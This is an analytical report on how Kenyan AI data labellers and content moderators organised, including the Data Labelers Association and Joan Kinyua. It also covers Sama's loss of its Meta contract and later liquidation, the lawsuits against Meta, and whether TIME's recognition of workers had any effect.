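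The Data Labelers Association grew out of a collective of ten data workers that formed at the end of 2023, according to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. One of them, Ephantus Kanyugi, said he realised his working conditions were unlawful only when he met Berhan Taye, a Stanford researcher studying the harms of AI. The collective wanted to form a trade union but found this difficult in Kenya, so it set up an association instead in early 2025. Kinyua traces the decision to organise to a visit by a German workers' council, whose achievements for its own members encouraged the Kenyans. The collective formed only a few months after Mathenge's listing, so he could have been an example to its members, but the influences they describe are much more direct.

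Kanyugi, by then vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, said in Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association* that workers had to pay for degrees, fast internet connections and good computers to earn a few cents per task. Kinyua, who began labelling in 2017, recalls in BMZ Digital.Global's *5 Questions for…Joan Kinyua* that workers had to stay above 95 per cent accuracy every day. A score of 94 per cent cost them their incentive pay and meant a compulsory Saturday shift.

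In February 2026, the association held one of its largest events, at the Nairobi Arboretum, to recruit members publicly and help them tell their stories. Koebler reported that it was campaigning for better pay, benefits and mental health services, and against strict non-disclosure agreements. According to the biography for her November 2025 keynote (Kinyua 2025, *Building Ethical AI from the Ground Up*), Kinyua also helped develop Kenya's first model contract and voluntary code of conduct for AI data workers. Companies can decline to adopt the code, but the model contract at least gives workers specific terms to ask for.

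Kinyua was not on the TIME list, but she has received the kinds of invitation that one might credit to it. Besides the keynote, she was invited to speak at re:publica, a conference on digital society in Berlin, and AI Now published its interview with her ahead of the 2026 AI summit in India. The title may still have helped Mathenge and Okinyi. The association started later, when they and others had already made data work a familiar subject, and it avoided the registration problem by not being a union.

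The association also had help from researchers. In *Organizing Across Borders*, Kinyua acknowledges a continuing partnership with the Data Workers' Inquiry, the research project led by Miceli. TIME honoured Miceli for this project in 2025, after the association had been formed.

Kinyua told AI Now that "naming and shaming" companies had been effective where laws had not, because companies did not want bad publicity for their products. This supports the value of investigations such as TIME's report on the OpenAI contract more than the value of a list of influential people, which publicises the worker's name and also honours the company's chief executive.

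### Sama's collapse and the claims against Meta

The largest changes for Sama's workers came from its loss of business with Meta. In *Meta closes east African content moderation hub run by Sama*, Criddle and Murgia (2023) report that Meta first hired the company in 2017 to label data, and that within two years its Nairobi office was also moderating some of the most disturbing material on Meta's platforms. In January 2023, Sama announced that it would stop moderating content and concentrate on labelling. Criddle and Murgia report around 200 job losses, while TIME later reported around 260.

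In June 2023, three months before the first TIME100 AI list, a Kenyan court ruled that Meta was the moderators' primary employer. In September 2024, Meta's appeal was pending and it had still not made the redundancy payments the moderators believed it owed them. Kinyua described the case as still going on in February 2026. She said Meta had argued that it could not be sued in Kenya because it was not registered there.

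Sama continued to label data for Meta until 2026. On 16 April it gave notice that it would make 1,108 people redundant in Nairobi because Meta had ended a major contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The number of redundancies was more than two and a half times the union's last reported membership. Sama said it had tried to keep the work and was supporting the people affected. Its country lead, Annepeace Alwala, called changes in clients' programmes standard in the industry. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026) noted that labour activists had criticised working conditions at Sama, but this does not establish that their criticism led Meta to end the contract.

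Seven months later, on 9 November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down and selling its assets, based on a letter to creditors. The lawsuits may well have contributed, but Sama had reason to emphasise causes outside its control when writing to creditors, and it had just lost a contract that supported a large part of its Nairobi operation.

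Neither event can be credited to TIME's list. Meta ended the contract two and a half years after Mathenge's listing and 19 months after Okinyi's, and nothing connects its decision to either man. The legal fight with the moderators began before the first list appeared. TIME's journalism is more likely to have had some influence, since its 2022 investigation made the allegations about Sama's Facebook work widely known, though Sama has denied that they were why it stopped moderating for Meta.

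The collapse is a mixed result for the campaign. Mathenge and Okinyi wanted better pay and protection for workers in these jobs, and more than a thousand people have now lost their jobs. If the work moves to other countries, as Malgwi had warned, people with less legal protection could end up doing it.

More than 100 former workers are still seeking accountability for what they call exploitative conditions, according to Nabiswa in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*. In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that works on Africa's technology sector, called for compensation, investigations into the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). The group objects that the present system leaves workers to pursue claims against a contractor instead of the company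 that benefits from their work.

Sama's liquidation makes that objection more pressing, because workers may recover little from a company that is selling off its assets. Kinyua says that Kenya's Business Laws (Amendment) Act of 2024 allows workers to sue only the outsourcing firm, not the technology company behind it. If she is right, future workers in the same position could have a claim against an insolvent contractor but none against its client.
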